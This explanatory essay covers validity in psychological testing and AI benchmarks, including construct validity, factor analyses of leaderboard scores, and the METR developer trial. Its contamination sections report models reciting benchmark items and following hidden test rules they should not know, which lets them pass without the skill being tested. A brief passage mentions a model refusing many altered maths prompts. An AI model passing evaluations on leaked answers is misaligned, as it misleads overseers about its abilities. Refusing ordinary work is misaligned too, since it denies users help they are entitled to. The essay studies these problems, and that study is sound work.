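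Several psychologists objected to the revision. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, pointed out that a lack of information about range restriction does not mean that no restriction occurred. They recommended using national norms to estimate how much applicants' scores vary, then reducing the estimate by about 10% because applicants for any one job are more alike than the whole workforce. They also quoted a 1984 review which found that studies of current employees produced about the same validity as studies that tested people first and followed them up.

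Sackett, Berry and colleagues, in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, answered that the quotation left out half of the sentence. The 1984 review had found an average observed validity of 0.34 for cognitive tests in studies of current employees, 0.30 in follow-up studies where the employer had not used the scores, and 0.26 where the employer had. One would expect this pattern if the range of scores narrows because employers hire people by their scores. Sackett and colleagues also applied Hunter's method, with the 10% reduction, to a newer set of Employment Service studies and found that scores varied only 6% more among applicants than among employees.

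For the older studies, a published reanalysis with the same reduction implies a U of about 1.16, which would raise the revised figure for those studies from 0.32 to 0.37. So 0.31 may be slightly too low, but 0.51 looks much too high. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025), which some of the critics co-wrote, supports the continued use of these tests in hiring and admissions.

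The smaller, more recent figure comes from 113 studies done since 2000. Sackett and colleagues report one suggested explanation, that fewer people now work in manufacturing and more work in teams. Supervisors may therefore be rating cooperation as well as output, and reasoning ability helps less with cooperation. If so, the figure fell because the criterion changed, even though the test stayed the same. A validity figure applies to a test used with a particular criterion and group of people. This one concerns supervisors' overall ratings, so cognitive tests may still be very good at predicting who will do well in training.

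The revision also weakens the case for using cognitive tests in hiring. Dropping the cognitive test from a set of six hiring methods cut the set's validity from 0.66 to 0.46 under the old estimates, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 under the new ones. Cognitive tests also produce the largest average gap between white and Black applicants of any method in the comparison, 0.79 standard deviations. Some employers may have accepted this gap because they thought no other method predicted nearly as well.

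### Construct validity

None of these figures shows that a cognitive test measures cognitive ability. Reasoning ability, introversion and anxiety are *constructs*, attributes that people infer rather than observe directly, so there is no criterion to correlate the scores with. When Meehl's imaginary researcher used a questionnaire to find introverted boys, one auxiliary assumption was that the questionnaire measured introversion, which is a claim of *construct validity*.

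In 1955, Meehl and Lee Cronbach proposed a way to test such claims. They thought a construct gets its meaning from a theory that connects it to other constructs and to things people can observe. A theory of anxiety might imply that anxious people have a faster pulse before an exam, and that a sedative will lower their scores on an anxiety questionnaire. If these predictions come true, they support both the theory and the questionnaire. Psychologists also check that the scores agree with other measures of the same construct (*convergent validity*) and agree less well with measures of different ones (*discriminant validity*). A questionnaire that predicts depression just as well as anxiety may only be measuring unhappiness.

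This approach faces Duhem's problem, because when a prediction fails, either the theory or the questionnaire may be at fault. Denny Borsboom and colleagues later proposed a simpler definition, that a test measures an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer measures temperature because heat makes the liquid inside it expand.

Michael Kane instead assesses the conclusions that people draw from a test. In his approach, researchers state the conclusion and every assumption it needs, collect evidence for and against each assumption, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. He compares the assumptions to the spans of a bridge, because one weak assumption can make the whole argument fail. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) treats the two views as compatible, with Borsboom explaining what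 validity is and Kane explaining how to establish it.

A standard example shows why both are useful. In a primary school, children with bigger feet read better, because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. Shoe size therefore predicts reading ability, but on Borsboom's view it does not measure it, because learning to read does not make feet grow. Kane would add that shoe size supports some conclusions and not others. It can help someone guess which of two pupils in the school reads better, but not if the two are the same age.

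Some hiring methods work without anyone knowing quite what they measure. *Biodata* are answers to questions about an applicant's past. With *empirical keying*, psychologists score each answer by how well earlier employees who gave it did the job, whether or not they can explain the connection. Sackett and colleagues give this method a validity of 0.38, higher than their figure for cognitive tests. When psychologists instead score the answers by reasoning about which experiences ought to matter, the validity is only 0.22. But empirical keying needs a large sample of employees, and since nobody knows why it works, it is hard to tell when it will stop working.

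A test that measures a construct well may still predict poorly. Psychologists have long studied the personality trait openness to experience, for example, but its validity for predicting job performance is about 0.05.

### From a benchmark score to a claim about an AI system

AI benchmark makers face the same problems, since a benchmark is often named after an ability, such as reasoning, while its score is a percentage of correct answers. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply Kane's method to benchmarks and describe five inferences that people draw from the scores, each with its own conditions.

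| Inference | What one concludes | What is enough to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The model would do as well on new examples of the same kind | The test data are independent of the model, come at random from one population, and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It would do as well on other relevant benchmarks | Performance holds up on related problems and data, and scores on one metric are informative about other metrics |
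| Conceptualization | It is this good at the task in general | The benchmark captures the task, the data represent its categories, and the metric reflects success |
| Predictability | No model could do much better at the task | The models are varied, the data are plentiful, and they include the relevant information |
| Decision | People should use the scores in a certain way | The rule for using them reflects costs and benefits, is fair to different groups, and has no harmful wider effects |

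Their main example is ImageNet, a contest in which computer programs sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. The lowest error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Many people took this as proof that computers were getting better at recognising images in general, a conclusion that requires the first three inferences.

The test had enough images to generalize from. It had roughly 100 for each class, or about 100,000 in all, so an error rate of 3.57% has a standard error of only about 0.06 percentage points. But researchers had used the same test for years and kept the designs that did well on it, so their models might have become fitted to those particular images.

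In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked this by repeating the original procedure to collect new images. Models scored about 11% to 14% lower on the new set, but their ranking stayed the same. The newer, more accurate models lost less than the older ones. They should have lost the most if years of fitting to the old images had caused the drop, because their designers had learned from more past results. Recht and colleagues concluded that the two sets of images probably differed in some subtle way.

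This supports generalization but counts against extrapolation, because a subtle difference in how people collect photographs should barely affect a system that is good at recognising things. Other studies found the same pattern. The ranking of 16 ImageNet models hardly changed when researchers tried them on other sets of images. Six well-known methods that had improved results on ImageNet brought similar gains in models trained on a different collection, ImageNot. But small distortions of the images could make accuracy fall sharply.

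ImageNet illustrates a problem with conceptualization. Each photograph has one official label, although about 20% of the photographs could reasonably have several. To allow for this, the contest let a program make five guesses and marked it right if any of them matched. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, a program could therefore answer "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" and get full marks, while one that named two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier and two objects in the background would be marked wrong. When experts gave each image all the labels that fitted, the differences between programs shrank.

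Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is better evidence of which model is best than of how accurate any model is. A ranking may be enough to track progress in the field, but it is less useful to a hospital deciding whether to rely on an image classifier, because the best model may still make too many mistakes.

The last two inferences arise in their other example, a 2017 challenge to predict how American teenagers' lives would turn out. The organisers had data on 4,242 families, many of them poor, and 160 teams entered. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for whether a family would suffer material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for whether a parent would lose a job. These scores are roughly squared correlations, so 0.19 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44, whereas a cognitive test with a validity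 of 0.31 would score only about 0.10. Many sociologists found the results discouraging, but whether a prediction is good enough depends on what people plan to do with it.

The low scores also don't prove that nobody could do better. The data had 12,942 variables, about three for every family, which makes it hard to find real patterns. They also left out relevant facts. Researchers who interviewed 40 of the families learned that one girl had done better at school than the models predicted because she had strong support from people outside her immediate family. In another study, of people in their forties, models scored 0.53 for hourly wages. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore accept only the narrower conclusion that predictions of this kind will probably be poor with the data people usually have, particularly for young people from disadvantaged families.

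### How often do benchmark makers check?

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 53.4% of the papers presented some evidence of construct validity. This count is generous because it includes papers that only argued that their tasks were realistic. About 35% compared their results with those of a similar benchmark, and 31% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

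Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they wanted to measure, but almost half of these definitions were ones that other researchers would dispute. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete tasks from the real world. Many also took their questions from whatever source was convenient. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its authors choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a language model's score on it is a poor guide to how the model will handle larger numbers. (A model may also have seen the questions in training, which is a separate problem.)

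Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Suppose one model gets 80% of 500 questions right and another gets 82%. If the results are independent, the difference of two percentage points has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so it could easily be chance. In the challenge on teenagers' lives, researchers simulated new test sets by drawing repeatedly from the real one. For school grades, a team other than the original winner came first in more than half of the simulated sets.

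### One ability or many?

Suppose a model does well on a benchmark of professional work. If models that do well on it also do well on every other benchmark, it may not be measuring anything distinct. Psychologists study such questions with *factor analysis*, which tries to explain the correlations among many tests by a few unobserved variables, called factors:

score on a test = (loading 1 × factor 1) + (loading 2 × factor 2) + … + a remainder specific to the test

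In factor analysis, a test's loading on a factor shows how strongly the test depends on that factor. Human intelligence tests all correlate with one another, which led Charles Spearman to propose a general factor in 1904. Language models' scores on different tests also correlate, but it is less clear what their general factor is.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance shared across tasks. This factor also correlated with parameter count, so it may be a proxy for model size. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains some of the agreement between tasks, but much of it remains unexplained.

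Kearns then built an alternative in which model size influences several abilities, and these influence the scores along an S-shaped curve. The large factor split into three, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns attributes the split to including model size and calls the general factor illusory. But a version with the curve but without model size produced almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve must have made the difference. It corrects for the way percentage scores bunch up near the top and bottom of the scale.

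The alternative model also predicted scores on tasks that Kearns had left out, with an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method. This difference was not significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task. Kearns has shown that the number of abilities one finds depends on how one treats the scores, but has not shown which number is right.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used data on newer models to test in two ways whether benchmarks of economically useful work measure something other benchmarks don't. The data came from a public leaderboard in July 2026, where 96 model configurations (each a model with a particular reasoning setting) had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the twelve covered professional or agentic work.

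The structural test was a search for a separate economic factor. A standard rule keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than a factor usually does in random data of the same size. Twelve standardised benchmarks have 12 units of variance in total. The first factor accounted for 9.53 units and the second for 0.91, below the 1.57 the rule required, so Zhu kept only the first. That factor tracked the models' release dates. After the scores were adjusted for release date, still only one factor passed, so the economic benchmarks failed the test because they did not form a separate factor.

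To test prediction, Zhu hid the scores on one economic benchmark and predicted them from the other eleven. A single average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation. Three factors explained 81%, a statistically significant improvement, so the benchmarks seemed to contain more than one dimension useful for prediction.

Zhu attributes the disagreement to the tests' different standards. A second dimension has to be large to pass the structural test, especially with only 96 configurations, while even a small one can improve a prediction. The arithmetic supports this explanation, because the first dimension left only 2.47 units of variance in the unadjusted scores, and a second would have needed 64% of that to pass. In Mayo's terms, the claim that there is only one dimension has not passed a severe test, because the structural test would probably have missed a modest second one.

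The predictive result has weaknesses too. The three factors predicted the economic scores better than the average did with two linear learning methods, but worse with two methods based on decision trees. Zhu prefers the linear methods because they made smaller errors overall, which is reasonable, but the analysis plan had not specified a method. The three factors also improved predictions of the other eight benchmarks, by slightly more on average, so the result doesn't show that the economic ones are special. And when Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three were still available to predict it. Hiding all four at once would have been a better test of whether they share something that the rest lack.

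Zhu recommends comparing models released at about the same time, since a ranking of older and newer models mostly reflects their dates. This is like comparing the reading of children of the same age, and it suits a buyer choosing among current models. But it also restricts the range of scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a benchmark has a correlation of 0.80 with usefulness at work across all the models of the past three years, and that scores vary only a quarter as much among the current leaders. Applying the correction for range restriction in reverse gives a correlation of 0.32 among those leaders, so the benchmark would predict their usefulness about as well as a cognitive test predicts an employee's job performance. Neither Kearns nor Zhu could calculate the real figure, because a leaderboard has no outside criterion to compare with its test scores.

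## Can an AI system pass a test without the ability it is meant to show?

A benchmark that works well for most models can mislead about a model that can get the answers another way. In Mayo's terms, the test is severe only if a model without the ability would probably fail it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of models with the ability pass a test and 10% of models without it do. A pass is then nine times as likely from a model with the ability as from one without it. If the answers leak and 80% of models without the ability now pass the same questions, that ratio falls to about 1.1.

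### Contamination

*Contamination* is the presence of test material in a model's training data. Developers train language models on large collections of text, much of it from the internet, where people post benchmarks and their solutions. Outsiders can rarely check for contamination directly, because few developers publish their training data.

They can instead compare a model's scores on old problems with its scores on freshly written ones. A model that relied on memory should do worse on the new problems. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes such a comparison, using 89 programming tasks and a modified version of each with different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the modified ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% and 68.0%.

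Both models still solved most of the modified tasks, so they can't have been relying on memory alone. The modified tasks may also be harder, which could explain some of the drop. A model that had never seen the original tasks would serve as a negative control, but such a model is hard to find.

Another way to check for contamination is to compare results on material from before and after a model's training data ends. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks AI agents to rediscover published findings, did this separately for easy, medium and hard tasks, and found that agents did not consistently score higher on the older ones. An agent using GPT-5, for example, scored 38.6 on older medium tasks and 31.7 on newer ones, but 18.2 and 22.5 on hard ones. This is weak evidence that contamination had no effect. The groups shared only 40 tasks, and some scores had margins of error over 20 points either way,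 so the comparison could easily have missed a modest effect.

Some models can reproduce details that they could hardly have learned except from the test. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) had models guess missing parts of test items that could not be inferred from the rest of the item. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed correctly much more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated problems.

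Kimi K3.1 Pro showed similar knowledge on Terminal-Bench, where hidden tests check an agent's work. On 9 of 63 tasks, it stated a rule that appeared in the hidden tests but not in anything it had read during the task, compared with one task for its predecessor. In a separate probe, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the range of notes that a hidden test allowed each voice in a Bach-style harmony. A musician might have guessed those, since choirs have conventional ranges. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites a result that is harder to explain as a guess. Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict one of the hidden rules and found that Kimi K3.1 kept following the rule.

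The clearest case is ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model that Baidu released before training it to follow instructions. After solving a problem from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, it wrote out the next four problems in order, with their official solutions and a spelling mistake from the original. Across many such runs, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval word for word.

The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, giving no marks for any question it had recited. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among four models, while two of the others lost less than two points. But this rule assumes that a model would have got every recited question wrong without the leak. The published figures allow a fairer comparison, between the questions ERNIE recited and those it did not.

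| Benchmark | Share of questions recited | Score on recited questions | Score on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 85% | 99% | 97% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80% | 92% | 87% |

ERNIE did nearly as well on the other questions, so its fall to last place mostly reflects the scoring rule. That doesn't show it has the skill, because it had probably seen many of those questions too. The researchers counted only word-for-word matches, and by that standard ERNIE reproduced just 6% of HumanEval+, even though HumanEval+ uses the same problems with more tests and corrected solutions. Both its original and adjusted scores are therefore weak evidence of whether it has the skill, and someone would have to test it on new problems to find out.

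### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which had been a standard test of programming ability for a year and a half. Its 500 problems come from bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, a model reads the report and the code, then writes a fix that must pass hidden tests.

OpenAI explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Its engineers had audited 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, could not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that was not in the bug report, and others checked for fixes to bugs other than the one reported.

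The second reason was contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task for some problems. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the fix with the correct line numbers.

These two faults are worse together. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called *edit_only*, which the bug report didn't ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter with that name. On such a problem, a pass is better evidence that a model has seen the later code than that it programs well, because a good programmer who had not seen that code would probably fail.

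The flawed problems in the audit make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. The best score was already 80.9%, so further gains would have come increasingly from problems where memory helped more than skill. OpenAI did not estimate how much contamination had raised earlier scores, and these findings don't imply that the models program badly. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning turned up fewer leaks and no complete fix. Epoch AI now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

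### Shortcuts

A model that has never seen the test may still pass it by using a *shortcut*, a cue that happens to accompany the right answer. Psychologists call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had been watching for small movements that people made unintentionally when his taps reached the right number.

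*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier that relied on text to identify horses in photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a line of text in the corner naming their source. When the researchers cut out this text, the classifier could no longer recognise the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier labelled the car a horse. A neural network trained on the same pictures relied on the horse and its rider instead. Both systems had excellent test scores, so this difference could not be detected from the scores alone.

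Researchers now test language models in a similar way, by changing features of a problem that should not matter. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) replaced names in mathematics problems, or wrote "5 dollars" for "$5", and three models, including Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, changed their answers on 29% to 45% of the problems. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) changed the text of problems from a difficult American mathematics competition in 13 ways. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average, but most of the leading commercial models held up well. Claude was an exception because it refused many of the altered prompts, which is a different failure from getting the mathematics wrong.

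The strongest models' mathematical ability therefore doesn't depend on familiar wording. But a test like this can detect only shortcuts that the change disrupts. Changing the names in a problem, for example, will not detect a model that recognises the type of problem and applies a memorised method. That requires changing the problem's structure, as researchers did when they altered the boat size in the river-crossing puzzles.

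### Centaur

Shortcuts are more dangerous when people want a model to explain something, because it then has to give the right answers for the right reasons. In *Centaur* (2024), Binz, Akata and colleagues presented a language model as a step towards a unified theory of the human mind. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on the results of 160 psychological experiments written out as text. The data contained over 10 million choices by 60,000 people. In one typical experiment, people chose repeatedly between two slot machines to find out which paid more.

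Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. It assigned an average probability (geometric mean) of about 64% to the choices people made. The average was about 57% for existing cognitive models, which psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Centaur was better in 159 of the 160 experiments.

However, the people in the test group had taken part in the same experiments as the people in the training group. A system that had learned how participants usually respond in each experiment, without learning anything about why, would also have done well. Binz and colleagues therefore tried several harder tests:

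- They changed the story of a game from spaceships to magic carpets. Centaur's probability for people's actual choices was about 60%, against 54% for a cognitive model.
- They gave it a slot-machine experiment with three machines, after training it on versions with two. It scored 66%, and the cognitive model 38%.
- They tried logic questions, a subject they had kept out of the training data. Centaur beat the original Llama, but scored only 19%. The questions came from a law school entrance exam that normally offers five options, so if the experiment kept all five, blind guessing would have done slightly better.
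- They let Centaur play three games by itself. It explored and learned much as people do. In one, it predicted human players correctly 64% of the time and artificial players only 35%, and people also find the artificial ones harder.

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, with Puebla and other colleagues, did not think these tests were severe. In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), they argue that nobody had checked whether the model shared the basic limits of human thought. They changed the materials in two standard experiments. People can repeat back a list of about seven digits, but Centaur could often recall 256. In a reaction-time test, it answered accurately with a response time of one millisecond, or any other time the researchers requested. Bowers described these results in a comment on *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, a post on Mayo's blog, *Error Statistics*.

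Centaur's success could not have revealed this problem, because no volunteer in the original data had recalled 256 digits. A model with unlimited memory could still match people on short lists.

*Nature*, which had published the final Centaur paper in July 2025, rejected the critique. According to Bowers, the editor wrote that the researchers had acknowledged Centaur was not a theory, and that nobody should expect it to work in extreme situations. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur did not yet provide a theory of the mind, but could serve as a benchmark for new ones. Centaur predicted human players better than artificial ones, which he thought meant it had picked up something important about human cognition.

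This is a reasonable defence of Centaur as a tool for predicting the results of ordinary experiments. It is a less convincing defence of the 2024 paper's subtitle, which calls Centaur "a foundation model of human cognition", because limited short-term memory is one of the best-established facts about human cognition. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) note in *Not Even Wrong* that the *Nature* version made more modest claims.

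A reviewer at another journal, *eLife*, objected that one bad result might disappear with different training. That is true, but Orr and colleagues see this flexibility as the main problem. They argue that the same method could probably have fitted data in which memories grew stronger with time, or in which people remembered long lists better than short ones. Existing theories of memory rule out such results, so observing them would count against those theories but not against Centaur's method. The comparison with artificial players does not answer Orr and colleagues' objection, because it concerns what Centaur predicts after training on human data, not what else the method could have learned to predict.

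Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, found that other language models could fit people's choices in one of the central experiments about as well as Centaur did. These models had no special training on the task and received only retrieved information about it. So a good fit in that experiment is not evidence that training on psychological data made Centaur more like a human mind.

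A test by Wei Liu and Nai Ding also suggests that Centaur sometimes does not respond to the text of its prompt. When they told it "Please choose option A", it kept giving the answers that were correct in the original task. Ding compared it to a student who has learned tricks for guessing exam answers. But Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* points out that Liu and Ding tested only four tasks and did not address Centaur's success in new situations. A model that had only memorised answers should not have done well on the magic carpet task.

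Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, agree that a good fit is not enough, but they count Centaur's breadth in its favour because luck is unlikely to explain success across so many experiments. They are right about luck, but breadth doesn't rule out a shortcut that works in most experiments. For example, if people tend to repeat their last choice, a model could use that habit to predict their choices in almost every experiment.

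### Image networks that miss the arrangement

Bowers and a larger group had made a similar argument in 2023 about neural networks that recognise images. Many researchers regard these networks as the best available models of human vision. *Error Statistics* describes an experiment in which people and networks learned to sort objects into categories that depended on how the parts were arranged, such as whether one part was above another. Both did well at first. Then the researchers swapped the positions of the parts. People put the new objects in a different category, but the networks did not, because they had been sorting by the parts rather than their arrangement.

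The first test could not separate these two ways of sorting, because the parts and the arrangement had always appeared together. In *MindSet*, Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026) say that most comparisons between networks and human vision have this weakness, because they use ordinary photographs, where shape, texture and background all help to identify an object. Brain-Score, a well-known benchmark, ranks networks partly by how well they predict brain activity, and an earlier study found that these predictions for two visual areas depended largely on the backgrounds.

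Biscione and colleagues have assembled pictures from 30 psychological experiments so that researchers can test networks by changing one feature at a time. In one experiment, flipping the top half of an object's outline makes the object much harder for people to recognise, but usually makes little difference to a network.

Bowers complains that journals prefer papers that find similarities between networks and humans, and that reviewers often ask for a network that passes the test instead of a report that existing ones fail. If so, the published successes make the networks look more human-like than they are, much as selective publication inflates success rates in psychology. A better model would be useful, but researchers can show that an existing model is wrong without one.

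### Should language models take human exams?

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it compared the model's results on school and professional exams with those of human candidates. Other researchers have given language models intelligence and personality tests. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue that it is a mistake to treat the scores as measures of human traits. They point out that if a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm read zero, nobody would conclude that the robot was dead.

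Their argument is about construct validity. Psychologists design a test for a particular population and use factor analysis to check how strongly each question depends on the trait in that population.

Scores are comparable only if people and models with the same level of the trait have the same probability of giving each answer. Psychologists call this *measurement invariance* and check for it partly by comparing each question's loading in different groups. A test designed for English-speaking adults may fail this check for language models, or the trait may not exist in them.

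Sühr and colleagues show how a model can get human-like scores on a personality test by giving the same answer to every question. On a scale from 1 to 5, average human scores for the main personality traits lie between about 2.9 and 3.7. Many questions come in opposite forms, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and psychologists reverse the score on the second kind. A model that answers 4 to everything gets 4 on half of the questions and 2 on the other half, so its average is 3, which is within the human range. An average close to the human one is very weak evidence that the model has a personality, because a model without one could easily produce it.

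This is convincing for personality but less so for exams. A model can't pass a hard mathematics exam with new questions by giving every question the same answer. An exam score can mislead in another way, because examiners rely on certain abilities going together in people. Someone who can answer difficult legal questions can almost certainly read a long contract without losing track of who is selling what. Examiners have to test a language model's ability to read long contracts separately.

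### When behaviour is good evidence

Some critics go further and say that behaviour is no evidence of a cognitive ability unless there is a theoretical reason to think the system could have it. For example, they might require that the system's words have some connection to the physical world. They worry that people see minds where there are none, as users of the simple chatbot ELIZA did in the 1960s.

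Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, shows that this rule has an absurd consequence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can understand language only if its words are connected to the world, that there is a 50% chance they are, and that half of all connected models understand. The probability that the model understands is then 25%. Suppose also that if we knew the model was connected, passing a test would raise that probability from 50% to 80%. Under the rule, a pass should leave the probability at 25% as long as we are unsure about the connection. The pass would then have to lower the probability of a connection from 50% to about 31%, since 80% of 31% is about 25%. Doing well on a language test would therefore be evidence that the model's words have no connection to the world.

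A critic could reply that the rule applies only to models that certainly lack the connection. But then the critic has ruled out understanding whatever the test result, and the dispute is about whether understanding requires the connection. For anyone who is unsure, a pass should raise the probability of understanding, and the harder it is for a model without understanding to pass, the larger the increase should be.

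A system can also have an ability that works differently from the human one, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Centaur's recall of 256 digits counts heavily against the claim that it is a model of human memory, but it is excellent evidence that Centaur can remember digits. An image network that ignores the arrangement of parts may still sort photographs well when the arrangement doesn't matter, though its owner needs to know about the weakness in case it starts to.

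### Can anyone refute a claim of machine reasoning?

The mathematician Elchanan Mossel (2026) argues in *The Refutability Gap* that claims of reasoning and discovery by language models are not scientific, because nobody can refute them. He gives several reasons. Outsiders can't search the training data, so they can't tell whether a discovery is new. Developers keep changing their models, so nobody can repeat the experiment. Without full transcripts, readers don't know how much of the work a human did. Researchers seldom report failed attempts, or what they could have achieved without AI. He wants developers to publish their training code, searchable training data, model weights and complete transcripts.

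These are good reasons for doubt, but a claim that outsiders cannot check now may still be refutable. If a company says that its model can solve new geometry problems, a mathematician can write some and test the model on them.

AI systems have since provided a much harder test by solving problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices (square grids of numbers) grows as n to the power 9/4. Mathematicians had brought the known exponent down from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the true value to be 2. Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

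If the theorem were false, Lean would almost certainly have rejected the proof. The main risk is a mistake in translating the theorem into Lean's language, but people can look for that by reading the translated statement, which is far shorter than the proof. So the check is an extremely severe test of the claim that the theorem is true. It does not require any of the disclosures Mossel asks for, because a proof's validity does not depend on where it came from.

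The same proof is a less severe test of broader claims about the system that produced it. One such claim is that the proof is new, and Mossel's worry about training data is a weak objection to it. It is very unlikely that someone had published a proof of such a famous result without other mathematicians noticing, especially when many of them expected a different answer. The system may have found some of the ideas in its training data, but human mathematicians also build on published work.

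Another claim is that the AI worked alone. Lean would have accepted the proof even if a person had supplied the main idea. Only a record of the work can show whether someone did, so on this point Mossel is right to ask for transcripts. For example, in December 2026 Google DeepMind announced a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory. A computer had checked the main theorems, but according to Radar Digital (2026), the mathematician Carlo Pagano had guided the AI agents.

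A proof also doesn't show how often the system succeeds, because Lean will accept one good proof after a thousand bad ones. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on LessWrong, gives some idea of the success rate. It ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. The most solved in any earlier year was four. Since the ranking did not depend on which problems AI had solved, companies could not have produced this result by publicising a few lucky successes. But the analysis doesn't show how many attempts failed or what they cost.

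Mossel suggests that language models retrieve things they have read, more or less accurately, instead of reasoning. He cites a 2024 study in which changing the names or numbers in school mathematics problems lowered models' scores. But today's best systems have proved results that nobody had proved before, and they would have had almost no chance of doing so if they could only retrieve. The proofs are therefore strong evidence against his view, at least in mathematics. They are much weaker evidence that the systems reason as people do, or that they would reason equally well about a medical diagnosis, where no program can check every step.

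## Do benchmark scores predict how AI systems perform in use?

Scores on one AI benchmark predict scores on others well. Among the twelve benchmarks that Zhu analysed, the average correlation between pairs was 0.79. But testing a benchmark's predictive validity requires comparing its scores with an outside criterion, such as how long a programmer takes to finish a task or whether a client would accept the work.

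Researchers have begun to collect results from AI systems in use, and these usually look much worse than the benchmark scores. In *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues complain that scores keep improving while real applications are much less effective.

A gap of this kind can have several causes. The real tasks may be harder than the benchmark tasks or need different skills. The people using the model may use it badly. The benchmark may give marks for work that nobody would accept. Or the study may have tested models that are now out of date. Problems caused by inexperienced users matter to a hospital that offers patients a chatbot, but not to a company that runs AI agents unattended.

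### Do AI tools make programmers faster?

In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial of whether AI speeds up experienced developers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The 16 developers chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they already knew well. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI, which usually meant the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

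Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve over 60% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Both results can be right, because a model that can do most tasks on its own can still slow an expert down. As an invented example, suppose a developer could do a task in 60 minutes without AI, and that explaining it to a model and checking the model's code takes 40. If the code is usable 60% of the time and the developer otherwise has to do the task without AI, the average time is 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 64 minutes, about 7% longer than working without AI from the start.

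Knowing their projects well also made it harder for the developers to benefit from AI. One of them, Domenic, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. Someone who knows such a project well can fix a familiar part quickly, and the benchmark doesn't compare models with people who have that knowledge.

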